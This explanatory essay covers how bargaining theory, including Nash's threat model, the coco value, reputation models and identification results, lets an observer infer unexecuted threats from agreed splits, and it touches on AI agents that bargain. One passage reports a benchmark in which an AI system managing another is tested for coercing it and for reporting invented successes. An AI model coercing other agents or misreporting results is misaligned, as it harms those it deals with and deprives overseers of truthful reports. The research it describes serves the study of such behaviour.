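# Inferring Unexecuted Threats from Bargaining Outcomes

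## What is an unexecuted threat, and why look for it in the terms of a deal?

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how people, firms or states divide the gains from an agreement that each is free to refuse. It covers threats because they can change the division. An *unexecuted threat* is a commitment to harm the other side if it refuses, which the threatener never carries out because the other side gives in and pays or signs.

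*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions under which threats work, gives a simple example. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. If Bob believes her, he pays, because keeping $9,000 is better than keeping nothing. Alice now has $11,000. She hasn't pressed the button, and together they still own $20,000. An outsider looking at their accounts would see only a transfer of $1,000, which could just as well have been payment for an ordinary purchase.

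Courts and regulators care whether an outsider could tell the extorted $1,000 from the motorbike money, and lately so do researchers who expect AI systems to do much of the world's bargaining. To tell them apart, the outsider needs some idea of what the terms would have been without the threat, and bargaining theory has a standard way of working that out.

### The bargaining problem

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash introduced the model that the study of bargaining still starts from. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) describes it in three steps. The first is to list every agreement the two parties could reach, the second is to work out what happens if they reach none, and the third is to put a number on how much each party values each of these outcomes. The result is a pair of payoffs for each possible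 agreement, plus the *disagreement point*, which is the pair of payoffs the parties expect if they fail to agree.

Kıbrıs uses the example of a country that wants to join the European Union and is negotiating the tariff it will charge on European goods in the meantime. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the country does not join. The disagreement point is the value of that outcome to each side. Disagreement is the only outcome that either side can bring about alone, by refusing to agree. So neither side will accept less than its disagreement payoff, and anyone who can lower the other side's disagreement payoff can press for better terms.

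The *surplus* is what agreement adds to the parties' combined disagreement payoffs. The *Nash bargaining solution* is a rule for dividing it: choose the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. If the parties receive x₁ and x₂ from the agreement and would receive d₁ and d₂ without one, the rule picks the feasible agreement with the largest value of

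(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂).

Suppose two people can share 100 if they agree on a split, and get nothing if they don't. The disagreement point is zero for each, so the surplus is the whole 100. A 90–10 split gives a product of 900, 60–40 gives 2,400, and 50–50 gives 2,500, the highest possible, so the rule predicts 50–50. When the parties are dividing money and care only about how much of it they get, the rule gives each party its own disagreement payoff plus half of the surplus.

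Nash derived the product from four conditions. First, the parties leave no gain unclaimed. Second, if their positions are identical, they get the same. Third, the units used to measure each party's payoff make no difference. Fourth, if an agreement they would not have chosen becomes unavailable, they still choose the same one. Kıbrıs gives the proof that no other rule meets all four. Dropping the second condition allows a family of weighted rules, in which one party has more "bargaining power" and takes more than half the surplus. A party's fraction of the surplus is its *bargaining weight*, which is one half for each party in the symmetric case. The economist Ariel Rubinstein derived the even split in a different way in 1982, and Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, describes the two derivations as different justifications for it.

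An arbitrator can read a rule like this as advice about a good compromise, but Nash meant it as a description of what bargainers actually do. Kıbrıs says that on Nash's reading, one should judge the rule by how well it describes real negotiations. Detecting threats depends on this descriptive reading, because whether a split is even doesn't settle whether it is fair or was extorted. The 50–50 figure is useful to an investigator only as a forecast of what two uncoerced parties would have agreed to, and that forecast can be only as accurate as the rule's description of real bargaining.

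The model treats two negotiations with the same set of possible payoffs and the same disagreement point as the same problem, with the same solution, however different they are physically. Kıbrıs notes that critics have objected to this. A shopkeeper may expect nothing from a failed negotiation because she has no other buyer, or because the buyer has threatened to burn the shop down. If the payoffs match, the theory predicts the same price, because it doesn't take into account where the disagreement point came from. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, later extended the model to situations in which the parties can make threats and so help choose the disagreement point.

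### Why a threat that works leaves no punishment to observe

Alice and Bob's encounter has up to three moves. Alice decides whether to make a threat, Bob decides whether to give in, and if he refuses, Alice decides whether to follow through. The worse the threatened harm is compared with the demand, and the surer Bob is that Alice means it, the more likely he is to give in because of the threat, and the less likely anyone is to see it carried out.

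In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted brute force, which succeeds when it is used, with the power to hurt, which "is most successful when held in reserve". The punishments people see are therefore a poor sample of the threats people make, because they come mostly from threats that failed.

Political scientists ran into this problem with economic sanctions. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) argued that most successful sanctions are threatened and never imposed, because a government that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has every reason to concede before they start. Counting only imposed sanctions would therefore miss most of the successes, and he thought earlier research had overlooked them when it concluded that sanctions rarely win significant concessions and that governments impose them for symbolic or domestic reasons.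 His statistical analysis of sanctions with economic or regulatory aims strongly supported the argument.

Drezner could study threats because some record of them survived in his cases. Private bargaining often leaves no such record. One firm can threaten another in a phone call, or with a remark that means nothing to a third person. But the agreement itself tends to survive, since the parties usually need its terms in writing, such as a price, a percentage, or a clause about who stays out of which market. If the threat worked and nobody kept the messages, those terms may be its only public trace.

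### The enforcer's problem

An enforcer is anyone whose job is to detect coercion and act on it, such as a court, a competition authority, or the operator of a marketplace where software agents trade. The enforcer sees the agreed split. It may also know the size of the pie, meaning the total that the parties had to divide, and some facts about the parties, such as their costs or who else they could have dealt with. It does not see what they told each other or the disagreement point, which consists of expectations about something that never happened. The enforcer must use what it does see to decide whether one of the parties made a threat.

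If the theory forecast a 50–50 split and the parties agreed to 70–30, the enforcer has reason to look closer. Either something moved the deal away from the forecast, or the forecast was wrong. To find coercion, the enforcer has to show that a threat caused the difference. It can err by clearing an extortionist or by punishing a party that merely bargained well.

Threats can be hard to identify even when researchers can read the negotiation. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) gives instructions for classifying messages from driving agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A message counts as a threat if its core meaning is "If you do not change, I will make your bargaining situation worse." An aggressive tone is not enough. A warning that the talks may fail, or a mention of what the agent will fall back on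 if they do, counts only if the agent is using that prospect as leverage to make its opponent change course. These distinctions depend on what the agent said and why, and neither can be read directly from the split the two sides agreed on.

Tests of AI systems have the same advantage. Compassion in Machine Learning's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) describes a benchmark in which one AI system manages another that refuses to do a task. The researchers check whether the manager uses coercion and whether it lies about the result. The results differed sharply between developers. Anthropic's models did not make threats or report invented successes. Experimenters can observe threats between AI systems directly in a laboratory because they hold the complete record, while an enforcer who arrives after a deal has only the evidence the parties left behind.

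### Why the question has come up for advanced AI

The argument that makes unexecuted threats a worry in their own right comes from the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for the research group Forethought about whether a future with very advanced AI would turn out well. One of their grounds for hope is trade. Groups with different moral views could each give up what they care little about in return for what they care about a lot, and superintelligent AI could help by making contracts iron-clad. Threats could spoil this. If Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice does not, Alice can commit to mistreating animals unless Bob hands over resources. (A technology that makes promises binding would presumably make such commitments binding too.)

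The two philosophers are mostly concerned with threats that somebody carries out. Suppose that carrying out worst-case threats uses up 1% of all resources. If good and bad things weigh equally, the future loses only about two percentage points of its value. If bad things weigh a hundred times as much, the future is worse than nothing. But they add that people who hold the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carries out a threat. The mechanism is the same as in the example of Bob's $1,000, repeated until little is left. This is a possibility, not an estimate. It depends on one side making threats and the other declining to, and the two philosophers say they have not looked into threats in much depth.

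Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes in a footnote that legal systems already forbid extortion and blackmail, and that most have a concept of duress, which covers contracts that someone enters unwillingly or with "no reasonable alternative". But none of them excludes every threat of the kind the essay is concerned with, and the essay takes this as a sign that an objective line may be very hard to draw. The difference between a threat and a hard-nosed offer is indeed hard to define. Detection is a further difficulty, because even a perfect definition of extortion would do little good if nobody could tell which deals fell under it.

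*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, lists coercion and extortion among the forms that conflict could take. The target might be a person, such as someone whose secrets an AI surveillance tool has uncovered, or an AI system that acts for a person, if an attacker can hack it and restrict its resources. The survey warns that if the ability of AI systems to mount cyberattacks grows faster than the ability to defend against them, this kind of conflict could take fewer resources and become more widespread and perhaps harder to detect.

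Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome that wastes something, meaning that one party could have done better without the other doing worse. If Bob refuses and Alice presses the button, $10,500 is lost, so the outcome counts as conflict. If Bob pays, nothing is wasted and the outcome doesn't count, even though the threat got Alice what she wanted. An enforcer who looked for waste would therefore miss the threats that succeeded.

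Some of the technical work on AI bargaining also focuses on the damage done when a threat is carried out. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can give the AI agent that negotiates for him a *surrogate goal* by instructing it to treat Alice burning $100 as exactly as bad as the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same, and if the agent refuses and she goes ahead, Bob is unharmed. Across 101 test scenarios, the best methods came far closer than a simple instruction to making a language model respond the same way to both kinds of threat.

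The method is designed to leave Alice's chances of success unchanged. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, writes that the wider family of methods that includes surrogate goals is attractive partly because it can reduce the harm from conflict without shifting bargaining power, which gives every party a reason to accept it. The method would protect Bob from the advertisements, but his agent would still yield to the demand and give up the market as often as before.

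## How does a threat change the agreed split?

In Nash's 1950 theory, the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if the talks fail, is set outside the bargaining. For example, the old tariff stays in force, or two people go home with nothing, and neither side can change that. In his 1953 paper, Nash let the parties choose it. Each side decides what it will do to the other if the talks fail, and the two decisions together determine the disagreement point. Economists call this a *variable-threat model*. It gives an exact value for a threat, provided that threats bind the people who make them. Much of the later work examines what happens when threats aren't binding.

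### The order of moves

Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) describe the model in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, the record of a seminar held for Nash's Nobel prize. Each party first commits to a threat it cannot take back. Then both state their demands. If the pie is large enough to cover both demands, each party gets what it asked for. If it isn't, there is no deal and both have to carry out their threats.

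Many pairs of demands are stable. With 100 to share, demands of 50 and 50 are stable because the deal would fail if either side asked for more. The same is true of 80 and 20, and of any other pair that adds up to 100 and leaves both sides better off than failure would. Nash narrowed these down by supposing that the parties are slightly unsure which demands are compatible, so that asking for a little more slightly raises the risk of failure. As the uncertainty shrinks towards zero, the stable pairs converge on the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The demand stage therefore ends at the Nash bargaining solution, computed from the threats already in place.

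Both parties can foresee this when they choose their threats. Each therefore picks the threat that will lead to the best *agreement* for itself, even if some other action would leave it better off if talks failed. Because the agreement wastes nothing, a threat that improves one party's share must reduce the other's. Nash showed that this contest always has a solution, which gives each party a definite payoff.

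Nash also derived the same result from axioms by adding two conditions to his 1950 axioms. The first is that each party has a best threat, and the second is that a party cannot improve its result by giving up some of its options. Critics of the model have since challenged the second condition in particular.

### What a threat is worth in money

When the parties are dividing money and care only about how much of it they get, each still receives its own disagreement payoff plus half of the surplus. The surplus is the pie minus d₁ and d₂, so the shares work out as

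x₁ = (pie + d₁ − d₂) / 2 and x₂ = (pie + d₂ − d₁) / 2.

The threats affect the split only through the difference d₁ − d₂. Party 1 wants that difference to be as large as possible and party 2 wants it as small as possible, so the choice of threats is a *zero-sum game*, in which each side gains exactly what the other loses. Lowering the other side's disagreement payoff by a dollar helps a party as much as raising its own by a dollar.

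Two firms, party 1 and party 2, can earn 100 a year between them if they agree on a joint venture. If the talks fail and neither does anything to the other, party 1 earns d₁ = 20 a year by itself and party 2 earns d₂ = 10. The difference d₁ − d₂ is 10, so under an agreement party 1 gets (100 + 10)/2 = 55 and party 2 gets 45. The economists Houba and Bolt, in a book on the role of threats in negotiations, treat this case without threats as the natural benchmark.

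Now suppose party 1 can commit itself to a price war if there is no deal. The war would cut party 1's payoff by 5 a year and party 2's by 35, so the disagreement point moves from (20, 10) to (15, −25). The difference between the parties' disagreement payoffs rises from 10 to 40, and the split becomes 70–30. The threat leaves party 2 with 15 a year less, even though the war never happens. Party 2 still signs, because it would get −25 without a deal.

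The 15 is half the difference between the harm to party 2 and the cost to party 1, or (35 − 5)/2. Any threat that would hurt its target more than its maker shifts the split in the maker's favour. By the same formula, Alice's button is worth ($10,000 − $500)/2 = $4,750 to her, far more than she asked Bob for.

Party 2 may be able to threaten too. If it could also do 35 of damage at a cost of 5, and the damage from the two price wars simply added up, the splits would be:

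| | Party 2 makes no threat | Party 2 threatens |
|---|---|---|
| **Party 1 makes no threat** | 55–45 | 40–60 |
| **Party 1 threatens** | 70–30 | 55–45 |

Each firm gains 15 by threatening, whatever the other does, so both threaten and the split returns to 55–45, the same as with no threats. A breakdown would now leave the firms with −20 and −30 instead of 20 and 10, but this makes no difference in the model because talks never break down.

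At 70–30, party 2 still does better than the 10 it would earn with no deal and no price war. But *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) shows that bargaining from Nash's threats can leave a party worse off than an ordinary equilibrium without an agreement. If the price war's annual cost to party 2 were 80 instead of 35, the split would be 92.5–7.5, and party 2 would agree to a joint venture that gave it less than the 10 it would earn if the two firms left each other alone.

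All of these figures assume that the parties divide the surplus evenly, but not every theory makes that assumption. Esteban and Sákovics argue in *Endogenous bargaining power* that a party's strength in a conflict should also affect its share of the surplus. In their example, two siblings who dislike each other inherit ten euros. A legal fight would waste seven and leave the stronger sibling with two and the weaker with one. Nash's rule adds half of the seven to each amount and predicts 5.5 and 4.5. But the siblings could first guarantee themselves two and one, then bargain only over the remaining seven. If a fight over the seven would also favour the stronger sibling two to one, they can settle part of it in the same way, and repeat this until they have divided the whole sum two to one, 6.67 to 3.33.

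The two firms' earnings without a deal are also in a two-to-one ratio. If every smaller dispute between them kept that ratio, the same reasoning would give a 66.7–33.3 split without any threat, which is nearly the split that Nash's model predicts under the threat of a price war.

### The cooperative-competitive value

In the decades after the Second World War, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten each proposed a solution for bargaining with threats, some with an arbitrator in mind instead of two bargainers. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, showed that all the major solutions give the same split as Nash's when two fully informed parties can pay each other money.

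Their earlier paper, Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, explains the common answer by taking a game apart. Write A for party 1's payoff from any pair of actions and B for party 2's. Then

(A, B) = ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2) + ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2).

The first part is competitive, since one party gains what the other loses, and the second is cooperative, since both parties receive the same amount. Each party's share is its value in the competitive part, solved as a zero-sum game, plus its payoff from the best outcome of the cooperative part. This sum is called the *cooperative-competitive value*, or coco value. For the two firms, the cooperative part is worth 50 each. The competitive part is worth 5 to party 1 and −5 to party 2 without threats, and 20 and −20 when party 1 can threaten the price war.

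Kalai and Kalai illustrate the method with two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. Each decides every day whether to take a cart to the airport, which has 80 customers, or to the beach, which has 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach, where they earn $300 and $100. They could earn $680 in total if the first vendor went to the beach and the second to the airport. The cooperative part is half of that total, or $340 each. The competitive part adds $100 for the first vendor and takes $100 from the second, so the value is $440 for the first and $240 for the second. They reach this split if the first vendor pays the second $160 a day to go to the airport.

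The threat behind this payment is to go to the beach, which either vendor would be glad to do anyway because it is more profitable whatever the other does. Kalai and Kalai note that this doesn't hold in general. In the price war, for example, party 1 would lose money by fighting.

They also note that the value applies only when agreements are binding and the parties can pay each other and care only about expected money. They do not expect one solution to suit every situation, since people's behaviour has repeatedly departed even from the standard equilibrium theory.

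### Being paid for the power to do harm

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor (2022) accepts that the cooperative-competitive value gives sensible answers for hot-dog vendors but objects to its effects elsewhere. If everyone divides gains by this rule, everyone has a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting others, "Not to actually be used, mind you", but to influence negotiations. If one side can take an action that costs it nothing and that the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid, the rule entitles the first side to a payment of $500.

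Diffractor traces the trouble to one of the five axioms from which Kalai and Kalai derive the value. Under this axiom, gaining an option can never lower a party's payoff, which is close to Nash's condition that a party cannot profit by giving options up. The game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses, is a counterexample. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel will do well, since any sensible opponent swerves. If that driver gains a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that they take turns swerving.

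The proof relies on this axiom. If party 1 could only fight the price war, party 2 would have good reason to pay for a way out, as it might pay to avoid a flood. If party 1 then regains its peaceful options, its payoff cannot fall under the axiom, so party 2 must keep paying just as much to a firm that could simply leave it alone. Diffractor replies that being willing to pay someone who cannot avoid doing harm is no reason to pay someone who can. The essay proposes, as an unfinished alternative, fallback points that each party would choose even if it were not trying to influence the deal.

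One commenter replied that a driver with a steering wheel can still adopt a policy of going straight, and may do better by doing so, so the threat isn't an absurd hypothetical. The reply is fair, but it assumes that the driver can stick to the policy, and Nash had to assume this too.

The axiom loses most of its appeal as advice to an arbitrator when the extra option is a way of doing damage. Kalai and Kalai defend it on the grounds that an arbitrator should not punish people for revealing more options, since more options can raise the total available, but a price war doesn't raise the total. The value may still be accurate as a forecast of what a coercer could get, even though it is unattractive. If Party 1's threat to start a price war were binding, it would be worth Party 1 spending up to 15 a year to acquire and keep the ability to start one.

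### If nothing forces the threatener to act

Once party 2 refuses, the deal is gone, and party 1 can earn 20 a year by leaving party 2 alone but only 15 by fighting. Kuhn and colleagues quote Nash acknowledging this problem: "to execute the threat will not be something A would want to do". He concluded that A, the party making the threat, must be compelled to carry it out, and his model in effect includes an umpire who enforces threats as well as contracts.

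A real umpire, such as a court, will hold party 2 to a 70–30 contract it has signed, but will not order party 1 to carry out its threat of a ruinous price war. Game theorists after Selten came to require that threats be *credible*, meaning that the threatener would still want to carry them out when the time came. Applied strictly, this requirement rules out the price war in a single encounter. Party 2 knows that party 1 will not fight, so the split stays at 55–45.

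Firms often deal with each other for years, however, and a party may then carry out a costly threat to protect its reputation. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) models such a relationship. While two parties negotiate, each earns a payoff every period that depends on how they treat each other. Either can accept the other's standing offer at any time, which creates a permanently enforceable contract, but nobody enforces the threats they make before then.

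If both parties are certain to be rational, the model barely narrows down the outcome, because any efficient split that gives each side at least what it could secure without a deal can be an equilibrium. Abreu and Pearce added a small chance that either party is a stubborn type, who follows a fixed plan whatever happens. One possible type on each side demands the share that Nash's threat model would give it, accepts nothing less, and carries out Nash's threat until the other side agrees. Rational parties can pretend to be stubborn, and each waits for the other to stop pretending. As the chance of real stubbornness shrinks towards zero, the expected outcome approaches the split in Nash's threat model.

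In the example of the two firms, party 1 demands 70, which leaves 30 for party 2, and fights the price war while it waits. Party 2 holds out for 45, which leaves 55 for party 1. Waiting costs party 2 the difference between the 30 on offer and the −25 it is earning, or 55 a year. It would gain only 15 a year if party 1 gave in, so it will keep waiting only if it thinks party 1 is fairly likely to do so soon. Waiting costs party 1 only 40 a year for the same possible gain, so it needs less confidence that party 2 will give in soon. If party 2 expects party 1 to give in soon and it doesn't, party 2 quickly comes to believe that party 1 is genuinely stubborn. Party 1's reputation for stubbornness therefore grows faster than party 2's, and party 2, anticipating this, almost always gives in at the start.

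Without the price war, party 2 would have the advantage, because waiting would cost it only 20 a year and party 1 35. Party 1 could not then hold out for 70. With the price war, party 1 is willing to bear the cost of fighting because stopping would reveal that it had been bluffing, and it could then expect no more than party 2's offer. Since party 2 usually gives in at once, fighting rarely occurs.

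In a later paper, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) take up a suggestion Nash made but did not pursue for choosing among the equilibria of his two-stage game, and apply similar reasoning to a relationship with no fixed end. They argue that this gives Nash's solution a firmer foundation, and that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in an open-ended relationship.

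The 2007 result also requires that a stubborn party announce at the outset which stubborn plan it is following. *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts* (Wolitzky, 2011) drops this assumption. Some stubborn parties in its model are soft. They make the same demands as the tough ones and behave the same way during the talks, but they may give in over time. An opponent who cannot tell the two apart has a reason to keep waiting, so pretending to be tough no longer helps.

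In Wolitzky's simplest example, two parties have 2 to divide. If the only stubborn type is a tough one that demands 1, a rational party always gets 1. If soft types are common enough among the stubborn, a rational party facing another rational party can get almost anything between 0 and 2. The tough type demands Nash's share and makes Nash's threat in both versions. So whether reputation supports Nash's split depends on how common each stubborn type is, and outsiders are unlikely to know that.

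### Credible threats that allow many splits

Threats can also be credible without stubborn types, if the parties' later behaviour depends on whether the threatener followed through. Fernandez and Glazer (1991), in *Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents*, modelled wage talks in which a union that rejects an offer can either strike or keep working at the old wage until the next offer. They found equilibria in which the union strikes for several periods before the two sides settle, although both are rational and know everything relevant about each other.

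*Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) generalised this. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a yearly surplus. After each rejection, they choose how to treat each other for one period before the next proposal. The split depends on the payoffs they receive while talks continue, not on those from leaving for good. Every step must be in the interest of the party who takes it, given what both expect to happen next.

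Whether such a game has one outcome or many depends on the options the parties have during the talks. In the first of Busch and Wen's two examples, scaled to a pie of 100, one party can give up 20 to do the other a favour worth 60. Very patient parties can then end up anywhere between 30–70 and 70–30, because the possibility of the favour improves one side's position while it waits by enough that it can compensate the other in its next offer. In the second example, a party would have to give up 110 to do a similar favour worth only 90, so compensation is never worthwhile and 50–50 is the only outcome. Nash's threat model predicts 50–50 in both examples.

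If party 1 can start or stop its price war in each period and both firms are patient enough, Busch and Wen's formula allows any split from 55–45 to 72.5–27.5. The split is 55–45 when neither firm expects a price war, whatever happens. Party 1 doesn't start one because it would lose 5 a year without changing the split.

At the upper end, both firms expect party 1 to fight a price war whenever party 2 rejects an offer. They also expect that if party 1 ever fails to fight, party 2 will stop believing its threats and the terms will revert to 55–45. These expectations make party 1 willing to fight, because one period of price war costs it less than permanently worse terms. Party 2 knows this, so it accepts at once.

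The upper end is slightly better for party 1 than the 70 in Nash's model, because party 1 commits to fighting only after party 2 refuses, rather than after every breakdown. In this kind of bargaining, a party's position depends on what it earns after its own refusals, which is 20 for party 1 and −25 for party 2. Party 1's share is therefore half of (100 + 20 + 25), or 72.5.

Any split between the two ends can be an equilibrium. There are also wasteful equilibria in which the firms fight for a while before settling. These outcomes are possible even though each firm knows the other's payoffs exactly and reasons perfectly. Party 1 has the same costs, partner and ability to start a price war at 55–45 as at 72.5–27.5. The split depends on what the firms expect each other to do if party 2 refuses.

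## What can an observer work out from the split alone?

Nash's threat model predicts the terms of a deal from the parties' threats. An enforcer has to work backwards, inferring the disagreement point from the terms. This is unlikely to work if threats don't bind, because many splits can then follow from the same facts, so we assume for now that threats do bind and that Nash's formula holds exactly.

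### The best case for the enforcer

Suppose also that the enforcer knows everything about the two firms except whether either made a threat. Its *reference disagreement point*, which it treats as free of coercion, is (20, 10), what the firms would earn with neither a deal nor a price war. From this it predicts a 55–45 split, but the contract gives party 1 a share of 70. The *skew* is the gap between the actual share and the predicted one, here 15.

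Since a threat moves the split by half the difference between harm and cost, doubling the skew gives the net threat:

2 × skew = harm − cost, or 2 × 15 = 35 − 5.

The enforcer has measured a price war that never took place and that no document mentions.

The enforcer can work out only the net threat, though, which is the damage a firm could do minus the cost to itself. A firm that could do 30 of damage at no cost would get the same 70, and so would a firm that could do 130 of damage at a cost of 100 to itself. If party 2 had made an equally strong threat, the split would be back at 55–45 and the enforcer would find no skew. Strictly, twice the skew is party 1's net threat minus party 2's.

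The calculation also depends on all its other assumptions being right. In *Learning From a Piece of Pie*, a study of what an outsider can learn from how two parties split a sum of money, Chiappori, Donni and Komunjer (2011) point out that researchers usually assume each party values every extra dollar equally. They also give a formula for a case in which party 1's satisfaction grows with the square root of its share. For the two firms, that formula lowers the predicted share from 55 to about 51.4, even without any threat. Unequal bargaining weights would also change the prediction.

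### One number and two unknowns

Given the threats, the model predicts a single agreement. *Counter-terrorism analysis using cooperative game theory* (2021) proves this by supposing that two different agreements tie for the highest product of gains. An agreement halfway between them would have a higher product than either, so such a tie is impossible.

Going backwards, there is one equation and two unknowns. If party 1 receives 70 out of 100, then 70 = (100 + d₁ − d₂)/2, and so d₁ − d₂ = 40. The split fixes the difference between the two disagreement payoffs and says nothing about their level. All of these disagreement points lead to 70–30:

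| Disagreement point | What could lie behind it | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| (15, −25) | Party 1 threatens the price war | 110 |
| (50, 10) | Another partner has offered party 1 50 a year | 40 |
| (20, −20) | A large customer will leave party 2 if the venture falls through | 100 |
| (70, 30) | Both firms could do exactly as well elsewhere | 0 |

When the disagreement point is (50, 10), party 1 has found a better alternative without threatening anyone. The surplus is only 40, and each party gets half of it on top of what it could earn without the deal. The resulting contract is identical to the one the price war would produce. Using another major theory of threats wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because Kalai and Kalai showed that all the major theories give the same split when the parties are dividing money.

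If the enforcer doesn't trust the formula, it learns even less. A signed 70–30 contract then shows only that party 1 expected no more than 70 without a deal and party 2 no more than 30.

An observer could learn the missing number, the sum of the two disagreement payoffs, from failed talks. Two parties agree when the pie is bigger than that sum and walk away when it is smaller. At (50, 10), the firms would reject any venture worth less than 60 a year. At (15, −25), they would accept even a venture that lost a little money, because party 2 would rather share a small loss than face the price war. Chiappori and colleagues prove a general version, under assumptions discussed below, in which the smallest pie on which two parties will agree is the sum of two amounts, each depending on one party's circumstances. A pie of exactly that size leaves nothing to gain, so each party receives just what it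 would have had without a deal. But an enforcer that sees only one signed contract doesn't know which smaller ventures the same firms would have rejected.

### A disagreement point for every split

To test whether these limits come only from seeing a single deal, Chiappori and colleagues gave their observer far more data than any enforcer will have. For every size of pie and every combination of the parties' observable characteristics, the observer knows whether they agree and how they share the pie. The observer doesn't know what the shares are worth to the parties, or what they would get if they failed to agree.

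Their first proposition is that the observer can reconcile any pattern of sharing with Nash bargaining. When the parties agreed, the proof sets each one's disagreement payoff equal to the value of what it received. No other division would then leave both parties at least as well off as having no deal, so Nash's rule must pick the one that occurred. When they failed to agree, the proof sets the disagreement payoffs too high for any division to match. The point (70, 30) in the table is this construction applied to the two firms.

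The argument holds even if the observer knows exactly how much the parties value money. It also does not depend on Nash's rule, because it works for any theory in which nobody accepts less than their disagreement payoff. That includes practically every theory of voluntary agreement.

The proof explains every bargain by supposing that there was nothing to bargain over, but the result does not need that assumption. An essay that González Gómez wrote with Andrés Carvajal, included in the doctoral thesis *Three essays on Bargaining* (2012), shows that any finite list of splits fits Nash bargaining with both sides strictly better off for having agreed. This holds even if the observer knows one side's disagreement payoff in every case, because some value of the other side's disagreement payoff will always fit the observed split.

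For the two firms, an enforcer might take party 1's disagreement payoff from its accounts, which show that it earns 20 a year alone. The formula then gives −20 for party 2. Nothing in the contract could show that this figure is wrong, but it is wrong if there was a threat of a price war. In that case, the disagreement point that shaped the deal was (15, −25), because party 1's accounts show what it earns without a price war.

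### Assumptions that make the theory testable

Splits are evidence about disagreement payoffs only if the observer restricts what those payoffs can be. The simplest restriction is to assume that they stay constant across deals. González Gómez shows that this assumption makes Nash bargaining refutable, because it cannot explain a case where the pie grows and one party's share shrinks. But such a case doesn't show whether the constant payoffs or Nash bargaining was the false assumption. Someone may have made a threat that changed the disagreement payoffs before the second deal, or the parties may never have bargained in Nash's way.

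A successful fit would also be hard to interpret. Chambers and Echenique (2014), in *On the consistency of data with bargaining theories*, study splits of money among parties whose disagreement payoffs are fixed and equal. They compare Nash's rule with a utilitarian rule, which maximises the parties' total satisfaction, and an egalitarian rule, which makes the worst-off party as well off as possible. All three fit exactly the same data, those in which everyone's share rises when the total does. Under the utilitarian rule, the disagreement payoffs matter only as a minimum for each party's share. The same record of deals could therefore come from parties whose terms respond to every change in those payoffs or from parties whose terms would mostly stay the same.

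Chiappori and colleagues use a less drastic limit, an *exclusion restriction*, which is an assumption that a given variable affects one part of a model and not another. They assume that the size of the pie does not affect what either party gets if the talks fail. They also assume that each party has at least one characteristic that matters to it but affects neither how much the other party values an agreement nor what the other party gets if the talks fail. For party 1 this might be the number of other firms that would like to work with it, and for party 2 the size of its debts.

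To see how these assumptions lead to a test, write y for the pie, s for party 1's share, and a and b for the two parties' private characteristics. Nash's solution requires that

R₁(s, a) = R₂(y − s, b),

where R is the value to a party of one more dollar, divided by its whole gain from the deal. (For parties who care only about money, this just means that they gain equally.) Now let a rise slightly, and let the pie change by exactly enough to keep party 2's share where it was. Nothing on the right-hand side has changed, so the left-hand side must have stayed the same too. How much the pie had to change can therefore depend only on party 1's own share and characteristic. In symbols, that amount is

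(∂s/∂a) / (1 − ∂s/∂y),

and an observer with enough data can calculate it. If it varies with b, the theory is false. The same must hold with the parties reversed, and both shares must rise when the pie grows. Chiappori and colleagues also prove the converse. Any pattern of sharing that meets these conditions, and a consistency condition for parties with several private characteristics, is a Nash bargain for some set of preferences and disagreement payoffs.

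In the worked example, party 1's fraction of the pie is a logistic function (an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1) of a, b, their squares and their product. The pattern fits Nash bargaining only if the coefficient on the product is zero, which a researcher could check with an ordinary statistical test.

### What passing the test leaves open

An enforcer wants to know the disagreement payoffs, but passing the test doesn't reveal them. Chiappori and colleagues show that if one set of preferences and disagreement payoffs fits the data, a continuum of others does too. In the logistic example, the same splits fit both a party whose reluctance to gamble a given fraction of its share stays constant as the share grows and a party whose reluctance rises.

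Further assumptions narrow this down. If the observer knows one party's preferences and disagreement payoff, it can work out how much the other gains from each deal, up to the choice of units. Another possible assumption is that the private characteristics, such as payments each party receives if the talks fail, affect only the disagreement payoffs. Chiappori and colleagues prove that the observer can then recover both parties' preferences and disagreement payoffs, up to the choice of units and zero point.

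But this narrows the range of possible sharing patterns. It rules out the logistic example and any other in which characteristics like these affect each party's percentage but the size of the pie doesn't. The two firms show why. A difference of 40 between their disagreement payoffs gives party 1 70% of a pie of 100 but only 52% of a pie of 1,000.

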